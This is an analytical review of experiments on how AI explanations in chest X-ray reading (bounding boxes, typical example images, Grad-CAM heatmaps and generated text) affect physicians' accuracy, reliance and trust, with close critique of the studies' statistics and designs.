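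When the advice was right, accuracy was higher with boxes than with typical images by 17 points for the hernia and 18 for the fracture. These two patients account for about 60% of the overall gain. Across the other six, accuracy was 96.6% with boxes and 92.9% with typical images. For the pneumonia and one of the two pneumothoraces, boxes made practically no difference, and nearly everyone accepted the right advice with either display. How much boxes help in practice therefore depends on how common hard-to-locate findings are, which can't be estimated from eight chosen cases.

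With wrong advice, accuracy was higher with boxes in four cases and lower in four. In the fracture case, the box around the supposed nodule may have helped by drawing physicians' eyes to the broken rib. But only eight physicians across the two groups got this version right, and a split of six to two could easily be due to chance.

Only one patient was healthy, so this was the only case in which the AI could report disease where there was none. The box surrounded healthy lung, as it did for the false positives in the lung cancer pilot by Bernstein and colleagues, and fewer physicians rejected the advice with a box than with a typical image. The box may have made the false advice more convincing, but with 28 physicians in each group, a difference this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

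### Stated confidence and the physician's specialty

When the advice was correct, the benefit of boxes depended on the stated confidence and the physician's specialty. The next table shows how much boxes multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis compared with typical example images.

| | High stated confidence | Low stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internists and emergency physicians | 5.1 (β = 1.62, p = 0.002) | 1.1 (β = 0.07, p = 0.84) |
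| Radiologists | 1.8 (β = 0.56, p = 0.28) | 3.1 (β = 1.12, p = 0.03) |

Internists and emergency physicians gained clearly from boxes when the AI seemed sure of itself, and not detectably when it seemed unsure. Radiologists showed the reverse. Statisticians call this a three-way interaction, because the way confidence changes the effect of boxes itself differs between the professions. Its coefficient was −1.05 (p = 0.04). (The four coefficients in the table imply a contrast twice as large, presumably because the model measures confidence in standard deviations and the high and low points lie two of them apart.)

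Prinster and colleagues suggest that a box shown with high confidence sways non-radiologists in particular, while radiologists are especially sceptical of a typical image shown with low confidence. The first claim has better support than the second. For non-radiologists, the gap between the two coefficients is 1.55, which is hard to put down to chance. For radiologists it is 0.56, with a standard error of about the same size, estimated from the p-values. So although only one of the radiologists' two gains from boxes was statistically significant, the experiment doesn't show that they gained less from boxes at high confidence than at low.

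The pattern is also based on few errors. Physicians with boxes and right advice made only 42, an average of about ten for each of the four combinations of specialty and confidence. A few errors falling differently would noticeably change the table.

A more basic problem is that the boxes and example images changed along with the stated confidence. To imitate a real system, the team drew tighter boxes when the confidence was high and looser ones when it was low. The example images were classic at high confidence and subtle at low confidence. An internist who did better with "90%" and a tight box may have been responding to the box. A radiologist who rejected correct advice at low confidence may have done so because the subtle example looked unconvincing. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that shows the same box with different confidence numbers.

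The answer matters for heatmaps because they usually mark a larger area than the abnormality. If non-radiologists benefited because the box fitted tightly around the abnormality, they may benefit little from a heatmap that colours half a lung.

### Time, confidence and ratings

Physicians spent about 19 seconds per patient on the advice with boxes and 23 seconds with typical images, whether the advice was right or wrong. The regression coefficient of −0.19 is on a logarithmic scale, so boxes multiplied the time by e^−0.19, or 0.83, a 17% reduction (p = 0.01). These times cover only the period when the physician considered the advice, not the first look at the X-ray.

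The four-second saving is relative to a display that adds a second X-ray and a paragraph of text. Boxes may not save time compared with a plain diagnosis. In the eye-tracking experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, radiologists took longer with correct boxes than without AI. When the advice was right, boxes saved the most time on the hernia, which took 20 seconds with boxes and 31 with typical images. The healthy patient took 17 seconds with boxes and only 13 with typical images, perhaps because comparing one normal chest with another is an easy way to confirm that nothing is wrong.

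The kind of explanation had no detectable effect on how confident physicians were in their diagnoses or how useful they found the advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, physicians rated the advice 0.35 points more useful with boxes, with a p-value of 0.07 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.37 after it. Physicians may modestly prefer boxes, but the experiment doesn't establish this. AuntMinnie's headline, *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, is therefore misleading, especially since no physician in the experiment saw both displays and could compare them.

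Prinster and colleagues conclude that explanations can affect physicians without their awareness, but the ratings don't fully support this. Nobody asked the physicians whether the box or the example had influenced them, and a physician who had seen only boxes could not compare them with examples. Two groups can give equal ratings even if every physician knows what they relied on.

Usefulness ratings depended much more on whether the advice was right than on how the AI explained it. Radiologists rated wrong advice 1.23 points less useful than right advice, and the other physicians rated it 0.39 points less useful. In 2021, Gaube and colleagues found nearly the same contrast on a seven-point scale, where radiologists rated wrong advice 1.00 points lower and the other physicians rated it 0.40 points lower. Radiologists apparently sense more often that something is wrong with the advice, though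 many still follow it. Physicians in the 2024 experiment did not spend detectably longer on wrong advice than on right advice.

### What simple trust measures

Prinster and colleagues define simple trust as the percentage by which a physician's diagnosis aligns with the AI's advice, divided by the number of seconds spent on the advice. They describe it as a measure of reliance without verification. The value is large and positive when the physician agrees quickly, and large and negative when the physician disagrees quickly. Values near zero mean that the physician took a long time either way.

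Simple trust was higher with boxes than with example images, by 1.32 across all advice (p = 0.048), 1.37 for right advice (p < 0.001) and 1.32 for wrong advice (p = 0.03). The higher trust in wrong advice is the evidence that boxes may increase overreliance. Lower accuracy under wrong advice would be more direct evidence, but the drop was 2.5 points and not significant.

Because the measure divides by time, it can rise without any change in how often physicians accept the AI's advice. Suppose accepting the advice scores 100 and rejecting it scores −100. Two groups of physicians both accept 80% of the advice and reject 20%, for an average alignment of 60. If the first group takes 23 seconds per case and the second takes 19, roughly the times physicians took in the experiment, simple trust is about 60/23 = 2.6 in the first group and 60/19 = 3.2 in the second, which is a fifth higher.

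Speed has this effect only where physicians accept the advice more often than they reject it. Where they reject it more often, faster decisions lower the measure. At most about a quarter of the physicians reached the correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong, so acceptances probably outnumbered rejections in those cases too, although some of the other physicians will have rejected the advice and made a different mistake. The share of wrong advice that physicians accepted with each display would show whether boxes increased overreliance. Prinster and colleagues report accuracy and simple trust in their main results instead, but their data are public, so others could calculate this share.

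Dividing by time also gives hurried readings a lot of weight. On the same scoring, a physician who accepts after two seconds contributes 50 to the total, and one who accepts after twenty seconds contributes 5. A few people clicking through an online study could shift the average for a whole group.

Speed may not be a sign of trust. The term "simple trust" comes from philosophy. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019), in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, use it for a willingness to rely on someone or something without gathering and processing further information about how reliable they are. Ferrario and Loi (2022) describe trust in medical AI similarly, as relying on it with little or no monitoring. Neither definition mentions speed. A physician who decides quickly may have skipped the check, or may have checked quickly because the box showed where to look. In the hernia case, physicians with a box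 decided 11 seconds sooner and were right more often. Both blind acceptance and seeing the hernia at once inside the box would produce this result.

A website can record more directly whether physicians check the advice. Physicians could press a button to reopen the X-ray after seeing the advice, and those who did were literally verifying it. Prinster and colleagues recorded the total time each physician spent in the viewer, but used it in their models to control for how engaged the physician was.

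*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, avoids the problem by leaving time out of the measure. It recorded each decision before and after the AI's advice. The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where they were right and the AI was wrong. This measure separates underreliance from overreliance and can't change just because people work faster. Prinster and colleagues couldn't use it because their physicians looked at the X-ray before the advice but did not record a diagnosis at that point.

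Prinster and colleagues write that boxes may increase overreliance, and they acknowledge that the experiment may have had too little wrong advice to detect a fall in accuracy. Reliably detecting a difference as small as that between 23.6% and 26.1% would take about 4,700 readings of wrong advice with each display, and the experiment had 191 and 238. It therefore neither demonstrates nor rules out the danger that RSNA put at the top of its press release.

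### No plain advice to compare with

The experiment had no group that saw the diagnosis without an explanation and no group that worked without AI, so the 7.5-point advantage of boxes could mean that boxes helped, that typical images did harm, or some of both. Harm is possible, since in the review by Jackson and colleagues, two of the 13 studies that tested whether explanations changed clinicians' performance with AI found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained advice. Five found an improvement, and six found no effect.

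The arrow experiment can roughly stand in for the missing group, since it used the same vignettes and included correct advice without marks. Weighting the figures in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* to a group that is 60% radiologists, as in the 2024 experiment, gives an accuracy of about 86% without arrows and about 90% with them. Accuracy with typical images was 85.3%, close to the figure without arrows. This suggests that the typical images had little effect on accuracy and that the boxes account for most of the difference. But the two experiments had different participants, and the 2023 figures cover only six of the eight patients.

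Typical example images may influence physicians more in other settings. The lung nodule program in *Proto-Caps* explains its prediction with scores for the nodule's features and typical examples of those features. Six radiologists judged nodules with the prediction alone, with the scores added, and with both scores and examples. The explanations raised accuracy when the program was right and made wrong diagnoses more likely when it was wrong. Examples can apparently persuade physicians too, though the radiologists saw them only together with scores. Ud Din and colleagues found several studies in which explanations by example improved clinicians' opinions and decisions.

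Physicians in the 2024 experiment saw a whole second X-ray as the typical image, with no indication of which part was supposed to look alike. Programs of this kind can show more. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes models that compare parts of an image with patterns learned in training and add up the evidence from each match. Such a model can display the matching region together with the pattern it resembles, so the physician gets both a mark on the image and an example. Real models may fall short of this, however. Of the 101 papers that Le and colleagues analysed in depth, 26 provided explanations of this kind and only four tested whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

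For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence about local and global explanations in general. Prinster and colleagues call typical images global, but *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) classes explanations by typical example as local, because they explain a single prediction. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* treats using examples as separate from whether an explanation is local or global. Nobody in the experiment saw a plain account of how the program works and where it tends to fail, which would be global by any definition.

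No one saw a heatmap. When the advice was correct, radiologists who knew the diagnosis had drawn the boxes around the finding. A heatmap that highlighted the wrong part of the chest would not help a physician find a hernia behind the heart.

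## A heatmap added to a bare risk score

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of adding a computed heatmap to a risk score. One group of radiologists saw only the score from a real neural network, and another saw the same score plus the network's Grad-CAM heatmap. The group with heatmaps did better overall because they raised fewer false alarms. They also overruled fewer of the network's mistakes, but the experiment included only five such mistakes, too few to show whether the heatmaps were responsible.

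### Fifty X-rays and one question

The 113 radiologists worked in the United States and had been radiologists for 13.5 years on average. In February and March 2024, each of them looked at 50 chest X-rays online and judged whether each X-ray showed at least one lung lesion, meaning a nodule or a mass. Seven of the X-rays showed a lesion.

The AI's score ran from 0 (almost certainly a lesion) to 100 (almost certainly no lesion). The instructions stated that a score below 90 indicated a suspected lesion and that the AI could make mistakes, but did not give its error rate.

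Senoner and colleagues randomly assigned the radiologists to the two displays. The specificities in the table are derived from the detection rate and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and specificity. With the score alone, for example, specificity was 2 × 79.1 − 90.4 = 67.8%.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 61 | 52 |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
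| Lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Specificity (derived) | 67.8% | 77.2% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per X-ray | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

Balanced accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher with heatmaps (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3, p = 0.010). The radiologists in the heatmap group happened to have about three and a half more years of experience, but the gain was still 4.6 points after adjusting for this. The main analysis excludes radiologists who ran out of time, gave the same answer to every X-ray or did far worse than the rest of their group. Other combinations of these exclusion rules give gains of 4.0 to 5.3 points, and the 4.0-point gain just misses statistical significance.

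Heatmaps had no detectable effect on reading time. The published test result implies an interval from about 2.5 seconds faster to 1.7 seconds slower per X-ray.

### Fewer false alarms

Both groups found the same share of lesions, so the whole gain came from the 43 X-rays without a lesion. The average radiologist wrongly reported a lesion on about 14 of these with the score alone and about 10 with the heatmap added.

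Nearly all of that reduction came from the 40 X-rays that the AI had correctly scored as normal. The published rates imply that false alarms on these fell from about 12 per radiologist to just under 8. The heatmaps therefore helped mostly on images where the AI had found no abnormality, whereas boxes seem to help by showing physicians where an abnormality is.

One possible reason is that radiologists who were worried about a faint shadow dismissed it because the heatmap did not highlight it. The intensive care specialists studied by Nakamura and colleagues, who raised fewer false alarms after seeing a heatmap, may have done the same. How well this works depends on how the software scales its colours. If it stretches every map to the full colour range, even a healthy chest will have a red patch somewhere.

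Another possible reason is that the score was hard to read. Senoner and colleagues built it by inverting the network's probability and then stretching the result so that the cut-off for suspecting a lesion fell at 90. Suppose the cut-off was a 30% probability of a lesion. An X-ray with a 35% probability would then score about 84, which means "suspicious", and one with a 15% probability would score 95, which means "normal". Both look like high marks on a scale where 100 is healthy. A radiologist who read 95 as a 5% risk of cancer might well have reported a lesion as a precaution. A heatmap without strong colours over the lungs could have made the same advice clearer.

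If that is what happened, a line of text such as "no lesion suspected" might have worked just as well. Plain text was the only display that clearly helped radiologists in the Melbourne experiment by Tang and colleagues. Senoner and colleagues properly isolate the effect of the heatmap, but they compare it with an unusually awkward alternative.

The radiologists also had a lot of room to reduce their false alarms. Only seven of the 50 X-rays showed a lesion, but the average radiologist reported one on about 20 with the score alone and on about 16 with the heatmap. Senoner and colleagues attribute this over-reporting to caution, since missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary CT scan. But nobody had to order, pay for or undergo a scan in this experiment, so false alarms mattered even less to the radiologists than usual.

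For the same reason, how the radiologists compare with the AI depends on the measure. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, between the scores of the two groups of radiologists. It was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays (90%), while the average radiologist was right on 71% with the risk score and 79% with the heatmap. The radiologists compare better on balanced accuracy because there were so few lesions. Missing one of the seven lowers balanced accuracy by about 7 points, while a false alarm lowers it by only about 1. The heatmap group's lead over the AI was 1.6 points, less than a quarter of the drop from missing one lesion.

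### Five wrong predictions

Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to make experts more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. They reasoned that experts could compare the highlighted region with what they know and judge whether the AI's advice had a good basis.

The radiologists' data support the claim that heatmaps reduce underreliance, but not the claim that they reduce overreliance. With heatmaps, the radiologists rejected 18% of correct predictions instead of 28% (one-sided p = 0.001), a drop of about a third. But they also overruled fewer of the wrong predictions, 50.8% instead of 57.7%.

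The AI was wrong on five X-rays. It missed two of the seven lesions and raised false alarms on three of the 43 X-rays without lesions. These counts follow from its published sensitivity of 71.4% and balanced accuracy of 82.2%, which together imply a specificity of 93.0%, and the results table in the preprint's supplement confirms them. All of the experiment's evidence on overreliance comes from these five X-rays.

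Radiologists overruled the AI's wrong predictions in 176 of 305 readings (58%) with the score alone and in 132 of 260 (51%) with the heatmap. Neither the article nor the preprint's supplement reports a test of this difference, although Senoner and colleagues test the same comparison in their other experiments. A rough calculation that treats every reading as independent gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.10 and a 95% confidence interval from 15 percentage points fewer overruled with the heatmap to 1 point more.

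That interval understates the uncertainty, because it accounts for chance in who took part but not in which X-rays they saw. The average would have been the same if heatmaps had made no difference on four of the five images and lowered the overruling rate by 35 points on the fifth, which could have happened if one heatmap highlighted a convincing shadow. So the experiment doesn't establish that heatmaps increase overreliance, but it does make it unlikely that they greatly improve people's ability to spot the AI's errors, at least for these five images.

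The preregistered hypotheses did not cover this question either. They concerned overall performance, how much performance varied between participants, and how often participants followed correct predictions, a measure Senoner and colleagues called "trust". A radiologist who accepted everything the AI suggested would get a perfect trust score.

### Misses and false alarms

A single overruling rate combines cases where the reader finds a lesion the AI missed with cases where the reader dismisses a false alarm. Senoner and colleagues don't report the two rates separately, but their other figures limit what each could be.

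The average radiologist found 6.3 of the seven lesions in both groups. The AI had flagged only five, so radiologists must have found, on average, at least 1.3 of the two it missed, or about two-thirds. The overall rates imply that they rejected at most 52% of its false alarms with the score alone and at most 40% with the heatmap. Both groups therefore accepted the AI's false alarms more often than its misses. Without an unaided group, it is unknown how many of these mistakes the AI caused.

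These limits also narrow down the possible causes of the drop in overruling, if it was more than chance. If heatmaps had no effect on finding either kind of lesion, the drop came entirely from the three false alarms, which radiologists with heatmaps would have rejected about 12 percentage points less often. That would mean the coloured patch made false alarms more convincing. Alternatively, heatmaps may have helped radiologists find the lesions the AI had flagged while drawing their attention away from the ones it had missed. This would not show in the detection rate if the two effects cancelled out. The readings of each X-ray would distinguish between these explanations.

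Chapagai and colleagues provide some evidence on whether a radiologist could have recognised a false alarm from its heatmap. They tested the same type of network, trained on other data, on X-rays from the collection that Senoner and colleagues used. When the network flagged a finding, the hottest point of the heatmap fell inside the radiologists' outline 69% of the time, more often than for findings in general. But the heat was about as concentrated on the chest for wrong flags as for correct ones, so a reader who checks only that the heat lies in a sensible place would accept almost all of the false alarms.

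Heatmaps may offer more help with missed findings. Chapagai and colleagues found that when the network failed to flag a real finding, its heatmap was usually more concentrated on the chest than when there was nothing to find. The network had detected some evidence, but not enough to cross its threshold. In principle, a radiologist could use the concentrated patch to catch the miss. But the network's score was also closer to the threshold in these cases, so a radiologist who saw only the score had a warning too. All of this is indirect evidence for the radiologists' task, since only ten of the X-rays from that collection showed a lung lesion.

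Senoner and colleagues did not report how often their heatmaps marked the lesion. They compared the heatmaps with those from two other methods on the eight X-rays that the AI had flagged, and found average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63. This shows that the heatmaps did not depend much on the choice of method, but they could still have been in the wrong place, because three methods applied to one network can all highlight the same irrelevant shadow.

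### Circuit boards

The second half of the hypothesis did hold in a factory. Senoner and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens plant in Switzerland, who inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Again, one group saw a score and the other saw the same score with a heatmap. Balanced accuracy was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heatmap added. Workers with the heatmap found 93.0% of the defects, compared with 82.0% for the other group. They also followed more of the correct predictions (98.6% compared with 93.5%) and overruled more of the wrong ones. A repeat of the experiment with laypeople recruited online showed the same pattern.

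| Wrong predictions overruled | Score only | Score and heatmap | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 95 of 110 (86.4%) | 126 of 130 (96.9%) | 0.007 |
| Laypeople, same boards | 497 of 755 (65.8%) | 542 of 685 (79.1%) | < 0.001 |
| Radiologists | 176 of 305 (57.7%) | 132 of 260 (50.8%) | not reported |

According to the supplement, the factory AI also made only five mistakes, two missed defects and three false alarms. The laypeople saw the same boards, so their result confirms the effect only for those five images. The evidence that heatmaps help people overrule an AI is therefore about as narrow as the evidence against it, although its differences are much clearer.

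The factory task made it easy to check the AI. Workers saw a picture of a faultless board next to each board they inspected. When the heatmap highlighted a component, they could check it against the picture to see whether it was missing, wrong or turned the wrong way. Radiologists have no such picture, because healthy chests differ from one another. Senoner and colleagues give this as their reason for not testing laypeople on the X-ray task.

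The heatmaps also worked differently. The factory AI had learned only what faultless boards look like, and its heatmap marked where a board deviated from them. A worker could check each deviation by eye. A radiologist who looked where the Grad-CAM heatmap was brightest still had the original task of deciding whether the shadow was a nodule or two overlapping vessels.

Expertise may matter less than whether the task lets people check the AI's advice. Laypeople with no training became about 13 points better at overruling the AI, while radiologists with an average of 13.5 years of experience did not detectably improve. The article nevertheless concludes that heatmaps improved performance in both settings by letting experts check predictions against their own knowledge. The radiologists' data fit a simpler explanation just as well, which is that the heatmap made them more willing to agree with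 an AI that was right 90% of the time.

The same account might explain why other experiments find smaller gains. Senoner and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on diagnosing hospitalised patients, in which explanations added only 1.5 points of accuracy. Senoner and colleagues suggest that participants in that experiment trusted the AI less because they were also shown a deliberately biased version. But if explanations mainly make people agree with the AI more often, they will help less when more of its advice is wrong, regardless of how much people trust it.

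### Ratings

After the X-ray task, the radiologists rated the AI on seven-point scales. Those who saw heatmaps agreed slightly more that they could trust it (4.07 against 3.87) and that it was reliable (4.27 against 4.07), but these differences could easily be due to chance. The two groups gave nearly the same rating for how well it had performed compared with their expectations (4.48 with heatmaps and 4.49 without).

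Ratings of how easy the system would be to use differed most, at 5.66 with heatmaps and 5.16 without. This fits the idea that the score was awkward on its own, though it is one of 28 questions and the supplement reports no statistical tests for any of them. As in the experiments by Gaube and colleagues, physicians' opinions of the AI were poor predictors of how they used it. Heatmaps raised the share of correct predictions that radiologists followed by almost ten percentage points but hardly changed stated trust.

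### How close the task was to clinical work

Senoner and colleagues describe both tasks as representative of real work. This is more convincing for the factory task, because they copied the plant's own inspection task and interface. The radiologists worked in Qualtrics, an online survey tool. They saw the X-ray beside an enlarged view that followed the mouse, and the heatmap group also saw the heatmap on another copy of the image. Neither group of radiologists could return to an earlier X-ray. The radiologists took about ten seconds per image, whereas those studied by Agarwal and colleagues took around two and a half minutes but assessed a whole list of findings.

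Radiologists also answered only a single yes-or-no question, so one who overlooked the lesion but answered "yes" because of a harmless shadow elsewhere counted as correct. Heatmaps could therefore have changed how often radiologists identified the right spot without changing the detection rate. Detection was 90.4% in both groups, which left little room for improvement on just seven lesions. The interval for the difference runs from 4.5 percentage points worse to 4.4 better.

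The heatmaps may have looked more useful because the radiologists were not told how accurate the AI was. The group that saw only the score had little basis for deciding how much to rely on it, and rejected more than a quarter of the AI's correct predictions. If they had known that the AI was right on about nine X-rays in ten, they might have followed it more often, leaving less for a heatmap to add. A hospital would normally give its radiologists some information about the AI's accuracy.

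The use of one-sided tests affects the question of harm more than the main result. A one-sided test checks for a difference only in the direction the researchers expect, which halves the p-value when the result goes that way. The gain in balanced accuracy is also significant under the stricter two-sided test. But a one-sided test for better overruling can't detect worse overruling. For the radiologists, it would have given a p-value of around 0.95, which shows only that the expected improvement did not appear.

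The experiment differs most from practice in the share of X-rays with lesions, which was 14%. According to the supplement, roughly one in 500 chest X-rays shows a lung nodule. Senoner and colleagues argue that this difference hardly affects their findings because both groups saw the same images. Using the same images makes the comparison between the groups fair, but it doesn't show that the result would hold in a hospital.

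In the experiment, five of the AI's eight flags were correct. Among 500 ordinary X-rays, only one of which shows a lesion, an AI with the same error rates would flag about 35 healthy patients, and only about one flag in 50 would be correct. Radiologists would soon learn to distrust the flags, or the hospital would set a stricter threshold for flagging. Either way, most heatmaps marking a supposed lesion would be false alarms. The experiment's evidence on the effect of heatmaps in false alarms comes from three X-rays.

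## Heatmaps, written explanations and the two combined

The X-ray experiment by Senoner and colleagues contained only five wrong predictions, too few to show whether heatmaps help physicians overrule an AI. Kayser and colleagues used 24 X-rays with wrong advice and also tested written explanations, both alone and with a heatmap. Their participants accepted wrong advice more often with a written explanation than with a heatmap, but they liked the written explanations much better.

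### One network, four displays

The 85 participants were medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays. None were specialist radiologists, though a few were training to become radiologists. Most had studied or worked in the United Kingdom or Romania. Kayser and colleagues recruited them from 223 people who had filled in a screening form that included three test X-rays. The researchers wanted participants who knew enough not to depend wholly on the AI but would still pay attention to it.

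For each X-ray, participants saw a little information about the patient and one finding the AI suggested, such as pneumonia. They rated the finding "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". Each participant saw 20 X-rays with the advice alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The advice was right for 14 of the 20 X-rays in each set. Participants who finished in the top fifth earned double pay.

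The AI always suggested that a finding was present, so its wrong advice was all false positives. The experiment therefore can't show how explanations affect readers when the AI misses a finding. It also had no arm in which readers worked without AI.

All four displays came from the same network, although participants thought they came from four different AIs. The network first chose a finding. A text generator then used the finding and the network's image features to write a short justification. The generator had been trained on sentences from routine radiology reports in which a radiologist linked a finding to its evidence, with details such as location, size and severity. Because the text was written after the finding was chosen, it was not an independent check on the finding. Even when the finding was wrong, the generator tended to write the kind of sentence a radiologist would use to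 support a correct one.

### Rating the explanation separately from the advice

An AI can give a correct diagnosis with a poor explanation, or a wrong diagnosis with a largely correct explanation. To measure the advice and the explanation separately, Kayser and colleagues had three experienced radiologists judge both for each X-ray. The majority decided whether the advice was correct. The radiologists then rated the heatmap, the text and the two together on a seven-point scale, and the study used the average of their ratings as its measure of explanation correctness.

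The question depended on whether the radiologist thought the advice was right. If so, the radiologist rated how correctly the explanation accounted for the finding in that image. If not, the radiologist rated how correctly the explanation pointed to features that would be relevant to the suggested finding. An explanation for wrong advice could therefore still score well if it described something that was really in the image.

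A faithful heatmap can therefore get a low rating, if what it faithfully shows is a network relying on the wrong thing.

Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating, which gives four combinations with right and wrong advice. They illustrate each with a real case:

- Revealing (wrong advice, poor explanation). The AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partly collapsed lung, and the radiologists rated its explanations poorly. Participants did better on this X-ray with an explanation than with the advice alone. If a heatmap colours an area where the lung is plainly expanded, for example, a doctor has a reason to reject the diagnosis.
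- Confusing (right advice, poor explanation). The AI correctly identified aspiration, which is food or fluid inhaled into the lungs, but again gave poor explanations. Accuracy was lower than with the advice alone. A doctor who sees the wrong part of the chest highlighted may conclude that the diagnosis is wrong too.
- Misleading (wrong advice, good explanation). The AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage, bleeding into the air sacs, and the radiologists rated its explanations highly. Participants tended to agree with the AI. Blood in the lungs can look much like pneumonia or fluid on an X-ray, so an explanation can point to a real white area and still support the wrong disease.
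- Convincing (right advice, good explanation). The AI correctly identified pneumonia and explained it well. Accuracy was high, especially with the written explanation.

Kayser and colleagues chose 80 of the 160 X-rays the radiologists had rated so that good, middling and poor explanations were all well represented. Even in this selection, explanations for correct advice had much higher ratings than explanations for wrong advice.

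The reference standard is less reliable than in experiments that used CT scans or biopsies. The three radiologists agreed only moderately about whether a finding was present, with pairwise kappa scores between 0.45 and 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kayser and colleagues dropped X-rays that one radiologist had marked "not present" and another "definitely present", but kept those that one had marked "not present" and another "maybe present". Some participants who accepted "wrong" advice by answering "maybe" will therefore have agreed with one of the three experts.

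### Written explanations and wrong advice

Averaged over all the advice, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with a written explanation alone than with a heatmap alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both (p < 0.05 for each). Each participant saw six X-rays with wrong advice under each display, so the 6.2-point difference means that every three participants together accepted wrong advice about one more time.

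The averages came out level because written explanations made participants agree with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They agreed 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% of the time, on average, with the other displays, a gap of 3.5 points. The advice was wrong on 30% of the X-rays, and participants accepted about 6 points more of this wrong advice with text, which explains 1.8 points of the gap. The other 1.7 points must come from right advice, which participants accepted about 2.4 points more often. The 1.7-point gain from right advice almost exactly cancels the 1.8-point loss from wrong advice.

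If written explanations also did about 6 points worse than the advice alone, then by a rough calculation they would have come out about 1.6 points ahead overall with an AI that was right 90% of the time, even if participants had behaved the same way.

Kayser and colleagues conclude that written explanations lead to overreliance. Showing this requires a comparison with advice that has no explanation, but the significant differences across all the wrong advice are with the other two types of explanation. They do report a comparison with no explanation for the misleading cases, in which participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI with a written explanation than with none (p < 0.05). But at most about a dozen of the 24 X-rays with wrong advice can have been misleading cases, and individual X-rays could affect the result a lot because they varied in difficulty about twice as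 much as participants varied in skill. The evidence that written explanations are riskier than heatmaps therefore covers more X-rays than the evidence that they are riskier than no explanation.

The confusing cases, in which the advice was right but the explanation was poor, fit the same account. In these cases, participants given only text were 6.6 points more accurate than those given only a heatmap and 5.7 points more accurate than those given both. The participants given only text seem to have accepted the advice whether or not the text was good, which helped them when the AI was right.

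Kayser and colleagues suggest that text persuades because it sounds assertive or human. Text may also persuade because it is harder to check than a heatmap. A doctor can see at a glance that a heatmap is on the wrong side of the chest, but has to search the image for a faint opacity described at the base of the left lung, and may then see one because the text suggested it.

### When the explanation and the advice match

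In the revealing and convincing cases, the quality of the explanation matches the quality of the advice. The combined display did clearly better than the others in these cases. Kayser and colleagues give an accuracy of 76.5% for text in these cases, and the other figures in the table follow from the differences they report.

| Display | Accuracy in matching cases | Difference from both together |
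|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 77.3% | 6.3 points (p < 0.005) |
| Heatmap | 79.1% | 4.5 points (p < 0.05) |
| Text | 76.5% | 7.1 points (p < 0.005) |
| Heatmap and text | 83.6% | |

Some of the experiment's results lose significance after correction for multiple testing, but the boost from the combined display in matching cases remains significant. The size of that boost is less certain. Elsewhere in the article, Kayser and colleagues put the gain from the combined display at 4.3 points, without saying what they are comparing it with.

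In the confusing and misleading cases, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points (p < 0.05) and the combined display lowered it by 3.9 points (p = 0.06). Kayser and colleagues take this to mean that people would be better off with no explanation in these cases.

A doctor can't tell in advance whether an explanation matches the advice, because that would require knowing whether the advice is right. The value of a display in practice therefore depends on how often the two match. If the losses are relative to the advice alone, the combined display helps overall when more than about 38% of cases match. A heatmap on its own gains only 1.8 points in matching cases and would need about 73% of cases to match. In the experiment, neither display was significantly better or worse than the advice alone across all cases.

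Good explanations may accompany correct diagnoses, and poor explanations wrong ones, more often in ordinary use, because Kayser and colleagues deliberately chose X-rays with a wide spread of explanation quality. The combined display would help readers more than it did in this study if the AI's explanations failed mainly when its diagnoses did. Developers could work on strengthening that link as well as making the AI more accurate.

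The 6.3-point gain calls for caution for two reasons. First, the radiologists rated each type of explanation separately, so an X-ray can count as matching for the heatmap but not for the text. The displays were therefore not compared on exactly the same X-rays, though the statistical model allows for differences in difficulty. Second, most of the matching cases must have been convincing ones, since 56 of the 80 X-rays had correct advice. Much of the gain could come from participants accepting good advice more confidently rather than catching the AI's mistakes.

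### How a poor heatmap can expose a wrong AI

Suppose an AI reports pneumonia and its heatmap is brightest over the patient's shoulder. Pneumonia doesn't occur in the shoulder, so the doctor learns that the network was responding to something else and has good reason to discount the advice. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, one of the hopes for heatmaps is that they would let physicians see when a model is focusing on irrelevant spots.

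Experts choose believable places for the boxes that go with wrong advice, so the boxes in the experiments by Bernstein and colleagues and by Prinster and colleagues test roughly what Kayser and colleagues call misleading explanations. Unlike these boxes, a computed heatmap can reveal that the AI is wrong by marking an absurd place. Only in this respect may a less accurate mark be more useful than a perfect one.

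The participants' own ratings provide some evidence that this happened. After each X-ray, they rated how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right. When they correctly rejected the advice, they rated the heatmaps more useful the lower the radiologists had rated them. There was no such pattern for text or the combined display.

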